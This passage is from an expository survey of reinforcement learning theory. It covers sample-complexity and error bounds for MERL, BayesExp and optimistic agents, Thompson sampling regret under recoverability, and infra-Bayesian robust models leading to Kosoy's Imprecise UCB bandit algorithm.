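To show that no algorithm can avoid the first factor in general, Lattimore and colleagues constructed a class of N MDPs with the same four states, called 0, 1, ⊕ and ⊖, and the same N actions. In state 1, each action leads to ⊕ or ⊖ with equal probability, except that in the k-th MDP the k-th action has a slightly higher probability, by ε(1−γ), of leading to ⊕, the better of the two.

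Choosing an action in state 1 is like tossing one of N coins for a prize of up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, one coin lands heads 51% of the time and the others 50%. It takes on the order of 10,000 tosses to notice a difference of 0.01. There are 100 coins, and each toss takes about 100 steps to play out, so the agent needs on the order of 100 million steps. Known results on bandits turn this estimate into a theorem: no algorithm has a sample complexity below the order of

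N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(1/δ).

The dependence on N is linear because the coins are unrelated. When the agent learns that one action is ordinary, it can rule out only one of the N environments.

The remaining factors in MERL's bound come mostly from the algorithm and its proof. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) replaced them with much smaller ones in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*. Their algorithm, BayesExp, compares each model's predictions with those of a weighted average of all the models. If a surviving model's predictions for the next d steps are too far from the average's under one of the candidate policies, the agent follows that policy for d steps. It then adds the squared distance between the two sets of predictions to a running total for that model, and deletes the model when the total exceeds a fixed limit.

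This works because the predictions of a Bayesian average converge quickly to the truth along whatever path the agent takes, so the true model's total stays below the limit with high probability. Every exploration phase adds at least a fixed amount to the total of some surviving model, so the number of phases is bounded with certainty, and there is no need to determine which of two models is wrong. BayesExp compares predictions of both observations and rewards. MERL compares only returns, so it might keep a model long after an observation to which that model assigned probability zero.

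The resulting bound has a constant of 416. For the same 100 models, it is about 4.5 × 10¹² steps, which would take 52 days at a million steps per second. This is about 136,000 times smaller than MERL's bound. Lattimore and Hutter also raised the lower bound by replacing log(1/δ) with log(N/δ), so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant and one factor of log(1/(ε(1−γ))). They criticise MERL for not adapting to easy environments, and show that BayesExp has better bounds in some of them.

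All of these results concern the worst class with N members. Many classes are much easier to learn, and for them a bound proportional to N can be far too high. For example, an MDP with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action can lead to only two next states, has 20 unknown probabilities. Even if each probability could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ models, and an eleventh state would multiply this number by 100. Yet an agent that learns one probability can rule out nine tenths of the models.

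Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. For finite MDPs, their theorem gives a bound exponential in the number of states, although the true dependence is at most quadratic. Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) had already proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for MDPs with at most two next states per action.

The 2013 paper leaves open whether MERL performs well in such classes and only the analysis is too pessimistic. Lattimore and colleagues expect the answer to be subtle, because in some artificial classes an agent makes the fewest errors by going straight into a trap. MERL doesn't do this deliberately, so it does poorly by error count in those classes, which they blame on the criterion rather than the algorithm. But MERL doesn't avoid traps either. In the heaven-and-hell pair, the two models differ as much as possible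 on both actions, so MERL explores by taking one of them.

### Infinite classes

The bound for finite classes extends to infinite classes that a finite number of models can approximate. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all histories and policies:

D(ν₁, ν₂) = sup |V^π_ν₁(h) − V^π_ν₂(h)|.

This is only a *pseudo-metric*, because two different environments can be at distance zero if every policy has the same value in both. An *ε-ball* is the set of environments within ε of a given one. If a class is compact under this distance, finitely many ε-balls cover it.

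The modified algorithm treats each ball as a single model. A ball's score is the lowest score that any model inside it would receive, and if a ball fails the test, the agent deletes everything in it. The ball that contains the true environment never scores higher than the true environment would, so with high probability the agent keeps that ball. If N balls cover the class, the bound for N models still holds, but for errors of more than 2ε.

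The number of balls can be very large even for simple classes, because the distance takes every policy into account, including bad ones. Suppose that at each step the agent can bet on a coin, for a reward of 1 on heads, or abstain for a reward of 0. Let γ be 0.99. If the agent always bets, its value is 100 when the coin always lands heads and 99 when the chance of heads is 0.99. But if it bets until the first tails and abstains from then on, its value is 100 with the first coin and about 50 with the second. The distance between the two environments is therefore at least 50.

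A difference of η in the chance of heads changes any policy's value by at most η/(1−γ)². So for ε = 1, the balls can be intervals of width 0.0002, and 5,000 of them cover all possible coins. With a choice of two coins, the same construction needs 25 million balls. The bound grows by a factor of at least 5,000, although the agent could learn about each coin separately.

Some classes that are not compact have no finite bound. The simplest example is the class of all environments, because every policy acts badly infinitely often in at least one of them. Lattimore and colleagues give the class of all computable environments as a more interesting example.

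The computable class has no uniform bound, because an environment can reward the agent for guessing a hidden list of binary digits. At step t, the agent earns 1 if its action matches the t-th digit and 0 otherwise. For any deterministic agent and any number n, there is a list whose first n digits are the opposite of what the agent will choose, and whose later digits are 0. The agent is then wrong n times in a row, and each of these steps is an ε-error for any ε below 1. The environment is computable even if the agent is not, because a program can contain the n digits. Since n can be any number, no single bound holds for the whole class. A randomising agent does little better, because it still gets about half of a random list wrong.

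This class is not compact. Any two lists are at least 1 apart, because at the first digit where they differ, a policy that follows one list earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so finitely many small balls cannot cover all the lists.

Compactness is sufficient for a finite bound but not always necessary. Suppose each observation reveals the next digit. The environments are still far apart and the class is still not compact, but an agent that copies the revealed digits makes at most one error. Distance under this pseudo-metric measures how much the difference between two environments matters, not how hard it is to detect.

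Weaker guarantees may still be possible without a uniform bound. Leike and colleagues later proved that a form of Thompson sampling, which follows the optimal policy of a randomly drawn hypothesis, converges in mean to the optimal value in countable classes.

### Exploration without optimism

Like the optimistic agent, MERL deletes implausible models and acts on those that remain, but it chooses among them differently. When it explores, it follows the policy whose predicted value differs most between the models. When it exploits, it follows the first remaining model on the list, even if another model predicts slightly more reward. Sunehag and Hutter therefore count MERL among the agents that violate even their weaker axioms of rationality, and they say the same of BayesExp.

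Sunehag and Hutter object to MERL for the same reason they object to seeking out uncertainty for its own sake. They say MERL would try an option with a value somewhere between 0 and 0.3 over one with a guaranteed value of 0.9, because it looks for the largest discrepancy in values.

In this exact form, the objection does not apply to MERL's pseudo-code. The search there covers only policies that are optimal in at least one surviving model, and no model in this example ranks the second option first. But a slightly different example does work against it. Suppose that γ = 0 and two models make these predictions:

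| | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.80 |

Option a is optimal in model 1, and option b is optimal in model 2. MERL tries option a because its value differs by 0.70 between the models, compared with 0.15 for option b. An optimist tries option b because it could be worth 0.80. Trying b also shows which model is true, though it takes more tries because the difference is smaller. Relative to the best option, each try of b loses 0.05 if model 1 is true and nothing if model 2 is true, while each of MERL's tries of a loses 0.80 if model 2 is true.

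Optimism can also lead to losses. Sunehag and Hutter consider it rational to choose an option whose value lies between 0.2 and 0.85 over one whose value lies between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that gave equal weight to all values in each interval would expect 0.525 from the first option and 0.75 from the second, so it would choose the second. The optimist accepts the likely loss because the first option could turn out to be better, and the agent would then benefit from it at every later opportunity.

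In 2015, Sunehag and Hutter combined MERL's test with an optimistic choice of action. They present the algorithm for γ = 0, where the value of an action is its expected immediate reward. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest value in any surviving model. It then finds the surviving model that predicts the least reward for that action. If the two predictions differ by more than ε/4, the agent scores both models against the reward it received and applies the deletion test, as MERL would.

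They prove that for N models, with probability at least 1 − δ, this agent makes at most

Õ( N/ε² · log²(1/δ) )

ε-errors. The proof reuses two of MERL's lemmas, the survival of the true model and the bound on exploration phases. The link between errors and tests is simple. If the highest and lowest predictions for the chosen action are within ε/4 of each other, the true value of that action is within ε/4 of the highest prediction. That prediction is at least as high as the true value of the best action, so the step is not an ε-error. Every error therefore happens at a step that also tests two models, and the second lemma limits the number of such steps. Failure phases do not arise because with γ = 0 no future exploration can lower the current value.

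Like its deterministic counterpart, and unlike MERL, this agent may forever keep a model that is wrong only about actions it never takes.

For γ between 0 and 1, Sunehag and Hutter only conjecture that their agent satisfies MERL's bound. They expect the proof to be even harder than the one for MERL, an agent designed to make the analysis possible. MERL's design helps partly because the agent commits to one policy for d steps, so the return it receives is a fair test of two definite predictions. An optimistic agent that reconsiders at every step may change its policy before the d steps end. Sunehag and Hutter make a similar conjecture for a version of BayesExp that replaces pure exploration with optimism.

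The case γ = 0 excludes the situations in which optimism matters most. On the row of six states, an optimistic agent with γ = 0 would ignore the reward at the far end and stay at s1, and this would count as optimal. The finite bounds of 2013 and 2014 for agents that plan ahead in a general finite class of stochastic environments are therefore those for MERL and BayesExp, neither of which is optimistic.

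## 2013–2016: countable classes, environments built from laws, and regret

All the finite bounds so far require a class that is finite or can be covered by finitely many small balls. The class of all computable environments meets neither condition. It is *countable*, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list, but no single number bounds the errors in every one of them. An optimistic agent can still learn in such a class by taking environments from the list a few at a time. Its error bound then grows with time and depends on how far down the list the true environment is.

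### Adding hypotheses on a budget

Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, proposed an agent that holds only a few explicit hypotheses at once and keeps adding new ones. They were thinking of scientists as well as machines, since scientists can only test theories that someone has already thought of. The paper describes the agent mostly in words, and the theorems followed in 2015.

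The agent has a finite working set of deterministic environments and a *budget*, a function N(t) that grows without limit. Sunehag and Hutter state their theorem for γ = 0, where the value of an action is its immediate reward. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. Take the action with the highest reward that any environment in the working set predicts.
2. Delete every environment that predicted a different result.
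3. Count the steps so far at which the working set disagreed about the reward of the chosen action. If this count is below N(t), and no more than N(t) environments have entered so far, add the next one from the list.

Suppose the true environment is in the working set. If the whole set agrees on the reward of the chosen action, that prediction is correct, and the true environment predicts no higher reward for any other action. The step is then not an error. So every error comes with a disagreement, and every disagreement refutes at least one environment. The agent therefore can't make more errors than there are environments that have entered. By step t, the total is at most about

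N(t) + C,

where C is the number of steps before the true environment enters. If N(t)/t goes to zero, so does the share of steps that are errors, which makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's agent of 2011 met the same standard with random bursts of exploration. This one explores only when a new hypothesis promises more reward than the old ones.

The designer chooses the budget, and a slower one means fewer errors later but a longer wait for the truth. Here are two possible schedules:

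| | N(t) = log₂ t | N(t) = √t |
|---|---|---|
| Environments admitted by step 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Environments admitted by step 10¹² | 40 | 1,000,000 |
| 20th environment enters at about step | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| 1,000th environment enters at about step | 10³⁰¹ | 1,000,000 |

The logarithmic schedule works well only if the true environment is near the start of the list. About a thousand binary programs are shorter than 10 bits, so if the list orders programs by length, even a 10-bit environment doesn't enter until about step 10³⁰¹. Under the square-root schedule, it enters at about step 1,000,000, and the bound by step 10¹² is about two million errors, or 0.0002% of all steps.

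Sunehag and Hutter's 2013 paper also considers how to order the hypotheses. They would draw hypotheses at random, each with a probability equal to its plausibility given the history times 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis from the ones already suggested. A small variation on an earlier hypothesis has a short program of this kind, so it is likely to be drawn soon.

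In some classes, no agent can avoid an error count that grows forever. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. In the base environment, "down" always gives 0. In variant s, "down" gives 0 before step 4ˢ and 1 from then on. As in Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, an agent that permanently stops trying "down" misses the higher reward in every later variant. Suppose the optimistic agent uses the logarithmic schedule, and its list starts with the base environment, followed by the variants in order. In the base environment, it tries "down" once at each of the steps 4, 16, 64, ..., so it makes 9 errors in the first million steps and 19 in the first 10¹². In variant 3, it makes two errors and gets the higher reward from step 64 on.

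With a longer horizon, each new hypothesis can cause more errors. A new environment can change the agent's plans even though nothing has refuted the old hypothesis. Steps shortly before it enters can therefore be errors, because the value of the agent's policy at those steps already includes the change. Sunehag and Hutter estimate that each environment that enters after the true one adds at most 2ℓ errors, ℓ before its entry and ℓ before its refutation, compared with ℓ in the finite case. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, 2ℓ is about 920. If the true environment is tenth on the list and the schedule is logarithmic, the bound is about 14,000 errors in the first million steps and 33,000 in the first 10¹².

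### Environments built from laws

With a growing working set, the agent can handle infinite classes, but it may still have to refute hypotheses one by one. Sunehag and Hutter's other improvement lets it refute many at once. They describe each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A *law* predicts some of these features from the history and the latest action, and may apply only in certain situations. A set of laws is *complete* if, in every situation, each feature has at least one law that predicts it, and *coherent* if its laws never contradict each other. Every complete and coherent set of laws defines exactly one environment.

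Suppose a panel has k = 20 buttons, each of which always gives 1 or always gives 0. Each button has two possible laws, so there are 40 laws. An environment consists of one law per button, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 environments. The first press of a button rules out one law, and with it half of the environments that still fit the history.

The error bound follows from the deterministic bound for finite classes, in which each ε-error lies within ℓ steps before a refutation. Whenever the agent's observations refute an environment, they refute at least one of its laws. They never refute the laws of the true environment. If there are |T| laws, and any complete environment needs at least l of them, there are at most |T| − l steps at which a refutation occurs. The number of ε-errors is therefore at most

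(|T| − l) · log(ε(1−γ)) / (γ−1).

For the panel with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 20 × 460, or about 9,200. The bound that counts environments is about 483 million. A twenty-first button would add about 460 to the first number and double the second. (Both are far above the true worst case of 19 errors, because a wrong law here fails at the first press.)

Building environments from laws improves the bound on the agent's errors but doesn't change the agent. The environments that can be built from unrefuted laws are exactly the ones that fit the history, so an optimistic agent defined without laws would choose among the same environments.

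How much the bound improves depends on the class. Any class can be described trivially by treating each environment as a single law, and then the new bound is the same as the old one. The bound does improve for MDPs. With 10 states, 2 actions, known rewards and deterministic transitions, there are 10²⁰ environments but only 200 laws of the form "in state 3, action 1 leads to state 7". Each environment uses 20 of them, one for each state-action pair, so the bound is about 83,000 errors.

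This requires coherence. If an environment could follow a law only some of the time, one wrong prediction would refute the environment but not the law, and the agent would again have to delete environments one at a time.

The world also has features that no deterministic law predicts. In an example from the 2013 paper, Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that wants coffee. Its laws predict that walking to the kitchen will bring it to the coffee machine, but not whether the machine will be crowded. The agent estimates the probability of a crowd from known correlations with features such as the time and the day of the week. Only the laws can fail, so the error bound still depends on the number of laws. Sunehag and Hutter assume that the agent has already learned the features and correlations, which they admit is unrealistic. In *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity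 of Reinforcement Learning* (2015), they extended the law-based bounds to stochastic laws.

### Axioms for optimists and pessimists

These bounds show that optimism works in certain classes, but an agent with a low error count could still make clearly irrational choices. Sunehag and Hutter therefore derive the optimistic rule from axioms about bets. A bet specifies a gain or loss for each possible outcome, and the other side of the bet receives the same amounts with opposite signs.

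In the traditional theory, an agent accepts one side of a bet exactly when it rejects the other. (It may be indifferent, in which case it does both.) It also accepts any combination of bets that it accepts singly, and any bet that is sure to win. Such an agent must behave as if it had a single probability distribution and accepted the bets with a positive expected gain. Sunehag and Hutter consider these axioms right for an agent that can plan its whole life in advance. For an agent that has to decide as it goes along, they propose weaker ones:

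1. The agent either accepts or rejects each bet, and never does both.
2. If it rejects one side of a bet, it accepts the other side.
3. If it rejects two bets, it rejects every combination of them in positive amounts.
4. It rejects any bet that is sure to lose.

The second axiom only works in one direction. An agent that accepts one side may accept the other side too.

These axioms imply that the agent behaves as if it had a set P of probability distributions and accepted a bet when at least one of them gives it a positive expected gain. A bet is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. By the third axiom, the rejected bets form a convex cone, which, apart from its boundary, is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space has its own list of weights and contains the bets whose weighted sum is zero or less. Because the cone contains all sure losses, the weights cannot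 be negative, so they can be rescaled to probabilities, which makes the weighted sum an expected gain. Under the traditional axioms, the rejected bets fill a whole half-space, so P contains only one distribution.

The coin from earlier has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that wins 0.5 on heads and loses 0.5 on tails has an expected gain between −0.1 and 0.2, and the opposite bet has one between −0.2 and 0.1. An optimist accepts either bet. A Bayesian who puts the chance of heads at 0.55 accepts only the bet on heads.

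With "accept" and "reject" swapped throughout the axioms, the same proof yields a pessimist, who accepts a bet only if no distribution in P gives it an expected loss. A pessimist rejects both sides of the bet on the coin. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already given axioms for a pessimistic rule that uses a set of distributions, and infra-Bayesian agents follow a rule of this kind.

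The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer optimism to pessimism. Sunehag and Hutter favor optimism for agents that act because such an agent may have to take a risk to see anything, whereas an agent that only makes predictions sees the outcome whatever it does and so can be cautious. This argument is convincing when losses are recoverable and the agent has many later opportunities to use what it learns, but it is much weaker for a choice that the agent can make only once.

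### Several priors at once

The axioms also do not determine which distributions belong in P. For an agent in an unknown environment, each element of P can itself be a Bayesian mixture ξ, a weighted average of many environments. Sunehag and Hutter's *multiple-prior* agent has a finite set of such mixtures and never deletes any. At each step it updates all of them on the history, finds the policy and mixture that together give the highest value, and takes that policy's first action.

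For a single mixture ξ, two conditions are enough for the agent to approach the optimum in the true environment μ:

- **Dominance.** For some fixed c > 0, ξ gives every event at least c times its true probability.
- **Optimism.** From some time on, V*_ξ(h) ≥ V*_μ(h) at every history the agent reaches.

Dominance and the Blackwell–Dubins merging theorem imply that the value ξ predicts for the agent's policy is eventually close to its true value in μ. Optimism ensures that the predicted value is at least as high as the optimal value in μ. The policy's true value therefore comes within any ε > 0 of the optimum and stays there, with probability 1.

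When there are several mixtures, each must satisfy dominance, because the agent may follow any of them. Optimism is a weaker requirement because only one mixture has to be optimistic at each history, and it can be a different one each time. The optimism requirement is met automatically if the set contains the true environment.

The row of six states illustrates the difference. With γ = 0.9, walking to the far end is worth 3.12 in ν1 and −6.13 in ν2, so an agent with a single prior walks only if it gives ν1 a weight above about two thirds. Suppose instead that an agent has two priors, one with a weight of 0.9 on ν1 and the other with a weight of 0.1. Under the first prior, walking is worth 2.2 and staying is worth 0, so the agent walks. At s6 it sees which environment it is in, both priors put all their weight on that environment, and both conditions hold from then on.

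AIXI's prior is arbitrary because it depends on the language used to measure program length. Nobody has found a single natural choice of language, and there may be none. An agent with multiple priors can reduce this arbitrariness by using several languages. Sunehag and Hutter believe that such an agent would succeed in more environments than AIXI does, but having several such priors does not by itself guarantee that one of them is optimistic.

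In 2015, Sunehag and Hutter combined this agent with the growing working set to cover countable classes of stochastic environments. The agent adds a new mixture whenever the number of past disagreements is below the budget. For γ = 0, they prove that the number of ε-errors is at most the number of steps with a disagreement larger than ε, plus a constant, and that the agent eventually adds every mixture on the list. This is much weaker than the deterministic result, because a new mixture can disagree with the others for a finite but arbitrarily long time before their predictions merge, and no choice of budget controls how long. As a result, even the fraction of steps that are errors may not go to zero. They suggest deleting hypotheses after a fixed number of substantial disagreements and lowering ε with each addition, but leave the proof to future work.

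For countable classes, optimistic agents have an explicit bound on errors when the environments are deterministic. When the environments are stochastic, there is no proof that these agents are optimal even on average. BayesExp, which is not an optimistic agent, is optimal on average in the stochastic case if its horizon grows more slowly than time.

### Thompson sampling and regret

Thompson sampling also doesn't use optimism, and it has a regret result for countable stochastic classes. In the version that Leike and colleagues studied in 2016, the agent gives each environment in the class a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The tolerance ε that defines the horizon shrinks to zero over time, so if γ is fixed,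 the agent follows each sampled policy for longer and longer.

On the row of six states, with equal weights, the agent draws ν1 half the time and then moves right. With γ = 0.9, even a tolerance of 0.5 commits the agent to 7 steps, enough to reach s6. The Bayesian agent with the same weights never leaves s1.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected value of the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero in every environment of the class. If the weight of an environment ρ stays above some w > 0, the agent keeps drawing ρ and following ρ's optimal policy with at least a fixed probability. The same is true of the true environment μ. If ρ and μ made different predictions about either of these policies, the agent's observations would eventually drive ρ's weight down. After enough time, then, ρ's predictions about both policies are nearly correct. The value of μ's optimal policy under ρ is close to its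 true value, and ρ's optimal policy has at least as high a value under ρ. Since ρ's predictions about its own optimal policy are also nearly correct, that policy must be nearly optimal in μ.

This allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. Leike and colleagues give a class in which the agent almost surely returns to a false hypothesis infinitely often, with a large gap each time. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* avoids this by exploring with higher probability when it expects to learn more from exploring.

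*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) reports an objection to both optimism and Thompson sampling. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had found a bandit problem in which the most efficient way to learn is to take actions that the agent already knows to be inferior. In a simpler example, two options give average rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A third option gives 0 but reveals the answer. Trying the third option once loses 0.51 compared with choosing the best option. Telling the first two apart by trying them takes on the order of 10,000 steps and loses about 50 in total. But an optimist or a Thompson sampler never tries the third option, because it is not optimal under either hypothesis.

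### Why regret needs recoverability

The value gap takes no account of reward that the agent has already lost, so Leike and colleagues need a further condition to bound regret. An environment is *recoverable* if

sup_π | E^π*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where π* is the optimal policy and E^π is the expectation when the agent follows π up to step t. Values are on the scale from 0 to 1. In words, an agent that has followed the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one loses almost nothing compared with an agent that was optimal from the start, provided that t is large.

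The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts:

E^π*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V^π(h_t)] = ( E^π*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] ) + E^π[ V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) ].

The part in the first brackets is the value the agent has lost through past mistakes, and it goes to zero by recoverability. The rest is the value it will lose from now on by acting suboptimally, and it goes to zero by the theorem on Thompson sampling. A further lemma converts the discounted shortfall into undiscounted reward, so the regret over T steps, divided by T, goes to zero. The same proof works for any agent whose expected value gap goes to zero.

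The lemma requires discount weights that are positive, never increase, and have an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, the agent could explore for a constant fraction of its life. Geometric discounting meets these requirements but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose a good room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a bad room three steps away gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent in the bad room loses 27% of the attainable value, whether it is at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The loss doesn't go to zero, so this harmless environment does not count as recoverable. With discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t, and the agent loses 14% at step 100, 1.5% at step 10,000 and 0.15% at step 1,000,000.

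Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0.6 per step, or irreversibly take a reward of 1 once and then receive 0.4 at every later step. Taking the 1 has a discounted value of 1.4 and staying has a value of 1.2, so the optimal discounted policy takes the 1 and makes no ε-errors. But regret is undiscounted, and the agent then loses 0.2 per step compared with staying, for a total of about 0.2T.

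Recoverability excludes traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes dealing with them as a big open question for both kinds of learning theory, since the real world is full of traps, "most notably death".

### The missing rate

Leike and colleagues proved that regret grows more slowly than T, but they didn't give a rate. They call this a result on worst-case regret, yet the limit holds in each environment separately, and for some classes it can't hold uniformly. One such class is the hidden lists of binary digits described earlier, restricted to lists with finitely many 1s. This class is countable, and all its members are recoverable because the best attainable value is always 1. Any agent gets half of a random list wrong on average, so for every T there is a list on which its regret over T steps is at least T/2. Thompson sampling has sublinear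 regret in each of these environments, but there is no T by which it has learned all of them.

A rate therefore has to depend on the true environment, or the class has to be narrower. Leike and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Nguyen and others for a narrower class, given by a countable list of functions that turn histories into states. One of these functions must turn the true environment into an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it leaves for good whatever it does. The regret is then Õ(T^(2/3)), or about 10,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. According to Sunehag and Hutter, the algorithm behind this result also adds its hypotheses gradually.

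The optimistic agent with a growing working set achieves a rate of the first kind in deterministic environments where actions have no lasting effects. With γ = 0, it loses at most 1 in reward for each error and nothing on other steps. Under the logarithmic schedule, its regret over T steps is therefore at most about log₂ T + C. The hidden lists of digits are environments of this type. The lower bound of T/2 doesn't contradict this result, because C can be larger than T if the true list comes late enough in the enumeration.

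## 2020–2024: infra-Bayesian hypotheses and the first regret bound

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes realizability, an assumption that an agent much smaller than its world usually can't meet. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof uses an extreme case, an environment that always rewards the action the agent does not choose. To predict that environment, the agent would have to finish computing its choice before making it. Milder cases include markets, rivals and other people, which react to the agent and can be at least as complex as it is.

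A Bayesian agent can do very badly when all its hypotheses are false. Suppose an agent can either sit out or buy a ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if it correctly names the side on which a coin lands. The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.9 and that it is 0.1. When indifferent, it bets on heads. The person tossing the coin can predict the agent's bet and always makes the other side come up. The agent first bets on heads and sees tails. It now puts the chance of tails at 0.82, so it bets on tails and sees heads, which brings it back to equal weights. The agent loses 0.5 in every round, because heads and tails keep alternating and neither hypothesis gains a lasting advantage.

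In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy set out to solve this problem, also known as prior misspecification or nonrealizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the same problem, in which an agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible when it starts to learn. To solve it, they use hypotheses that leave some things open. In the coin game, the agent could add a hypothesis that allows any outcome. This hypothesis cannot be false, and it guarantees a reward of 0 because the agent can always sit out.

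### Robust models and the maximin benchmark

A *robust model* H assigns each action x a credal set H(x) of probability distributions over outcomes. An environment is *consistent* with H if, after every possible history, the distribution of the next outcome lies in H(x) when the agent takes action x. As with the coin of uncertain bias, the distribution may be different each time, and it may also depend on the latest action.

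Suppose action 1 sends a parcel by rail, and its average reward on a given day depends on the weather, strikes and the decisions of thousands of other senders. The agent cannot store a model that predicts this average exactly. But if the average never falls below 0.6, the hypothesis "action 1 has an average reward of at least 0.6" is true. As a robust model, this hypothesis assigns action 1 the set of all distributions with a mean of at least 0.6, and every other action the set of all distributions. The true environment is consistent with it, even though the agent does not know how the railway works.

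The condition has to hold every day, given what has happened before. If the average reward is 0.9 on even days and 0.3 on odd days, the long-run average is 0.6, but the environment is not consistent with the hypothesis. An agent that used the railway only on odd days would average 0.3.

In symbols, the maximin value, the highest worst-case expected reward of any action, is

v(H) = max over x of min over p in H(x) of E_p[r].

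In the railway example, v(H) is 0.6. A vaguer hypothesis, such as "at least 0.5", is true in more environments but guarantees less. The regret of an agent on H over T rounds is

T·v(H) − min over ν of E_ν[r₁ + … + r_T],

where ν ranges over all environments consistent with H. This number is never negative, because nature can always answer each action with its worst distribution and so hold the agent to at most v(H) per round. Nor can the agent raise the benchmark by randomising, because nature responds to the action the agent actually takes.

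Theories of adversarial bandits use a more demanding benchmark. An opponent fixes the rewards of all actions in advance, and the agent's regret is its shortfall against the single action that would have earned the most. That benchmark is undefined in the infra-Bayesian setting, because nature chooses an outcome only for the action taken, so there is no fact about what reward the other actions would have given.

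### Learning in the limit

The basic guarantee for an agent with a long future is *learnability*. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines it for ordinary environments. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret in every environment of the class goes to zero as γ tends to 1. Here, regret is the optimal value minus the policy's value, measured from the first step, with values scaled between 0 and 1. As γ increases, a fixed number of exploratory steps makes up a shrinking share of the total weight.

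The definition also applies to robust models if the optimal value becomes the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve over the consistent environments, and the policy's value becomes its own worst-case value over them. It excludes traps such as the heaven-and-hell pair, where an agent can lose nearly all the attainable value with its first action, however close γ is to 1.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior gives each robust model H a weight w(H). It considers the worst case separately within each model, scores each policy by the weighted sum of its worst-case values, and follows the policy with the highest sum. If the class of models is countable and learnable and every weight is positive, this agent learns the class.

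Hutter's 2002 proof for ordinary Bayesian agents carries over almost unchanged. Let Δ(H) be the regret on model H, at a given γ, of a family of policies that learns the class. The agent's regret on any one model is at most the sum of w(H)Δ(H) over the class, divided by that model's weight. This sum goes to zero as γ tends to 1. For any ε > 0, some finite set of models has a total weight of at least 1 − ε. Δ(H) goes to zero for each model in this set, and the remaining models together contribute at most ε to the sum.

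Some Bayesian agents that don't learn their class at a fixed γ do learn it in the limit as γ tends to 1. For example, the agent that stays at s1 forever when γ is 0.9 learns its class in this sense, because it explores once γ is high enough.

Learnability does not bound how fast an agent learns. An agent that always guesses 0 learns the class of hidden lists of digits with finitely many 1s, because its errors on any one list lose all their weight as γ tends to 1. However, that class has no uniform rate. Ordinary environments are robust models whose credal sets each contain a single distribution, so a rate for robust models also requires a narrower class of models.

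### Optimistic about hypotheses, pessimistic within them

Kosoy derived such a rate in her thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The journal version, which has the same title (Kosoy, 2025), gives the algorithm and the upper bound and refers to the thesis for lower bounds. Each of the bandit's actions, or *arms*, has an unknown credal set over outcomes, so every round is a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. Kosoy treats nature as a metaphor for whatever is hard to model, not as an actual opponent.

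Her algorithm, Imprecise UCB (IUCB), is optimistic when it chooses among hypotheses and pessimistic when it evaluates each one. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a standard optimistic method for bandits.) It calculates the maximin value of every hypothesis not yet ruled out, picks the hypothesis with the highest value, and pulls the arm that guarantees that value. If every credal set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary optimistic rule, because the worst-case expected reward is then the same as the expected reward.

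A case with two arms and two hypotheses explains why the combination works. Arm 2 always pays 0.5. Under hypothesis A, the average reward of arm 1 is always between 0.7 and 0.9, and under hypothesis B it is between 0.2 and 0.9. The maximin value is 0.7 under A, from arm 1, and 0.5 under B, from arm 2. Three possible agents compare as follows:

| Choice among hypotheses | Value of each hypothesis | Behaviour | Lasting regret per round if A is true and arm 1 averages 0.7 | Lasting regret per round if B is true and arm 1 averages 0.2 |
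|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Worst case | Arm 1, then arm 2 if A fails | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | Always arm 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Optimistic | Best case | Always arm 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The agent that is pessimistic throughout never tries arm 1, so it never learns whether A is true. The agent that is optimistic throughout assumes arm 1 will yield 0.9 but gets 0.2. It never revises this assumption, because an average of 0.2 is consistent with B. Bad results don't refute a best case, because it is only a possibility, but the agent does learn when results violate a guarantee.

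With the mixed rule, the agent pulls arm 1 because A guarantees 0.7. As long as arm 1 yields at least 0.7 on average, the agent has no regret, whether or not A is true. If it yields noticeably less, A is false, and the agent switches to arm 2.

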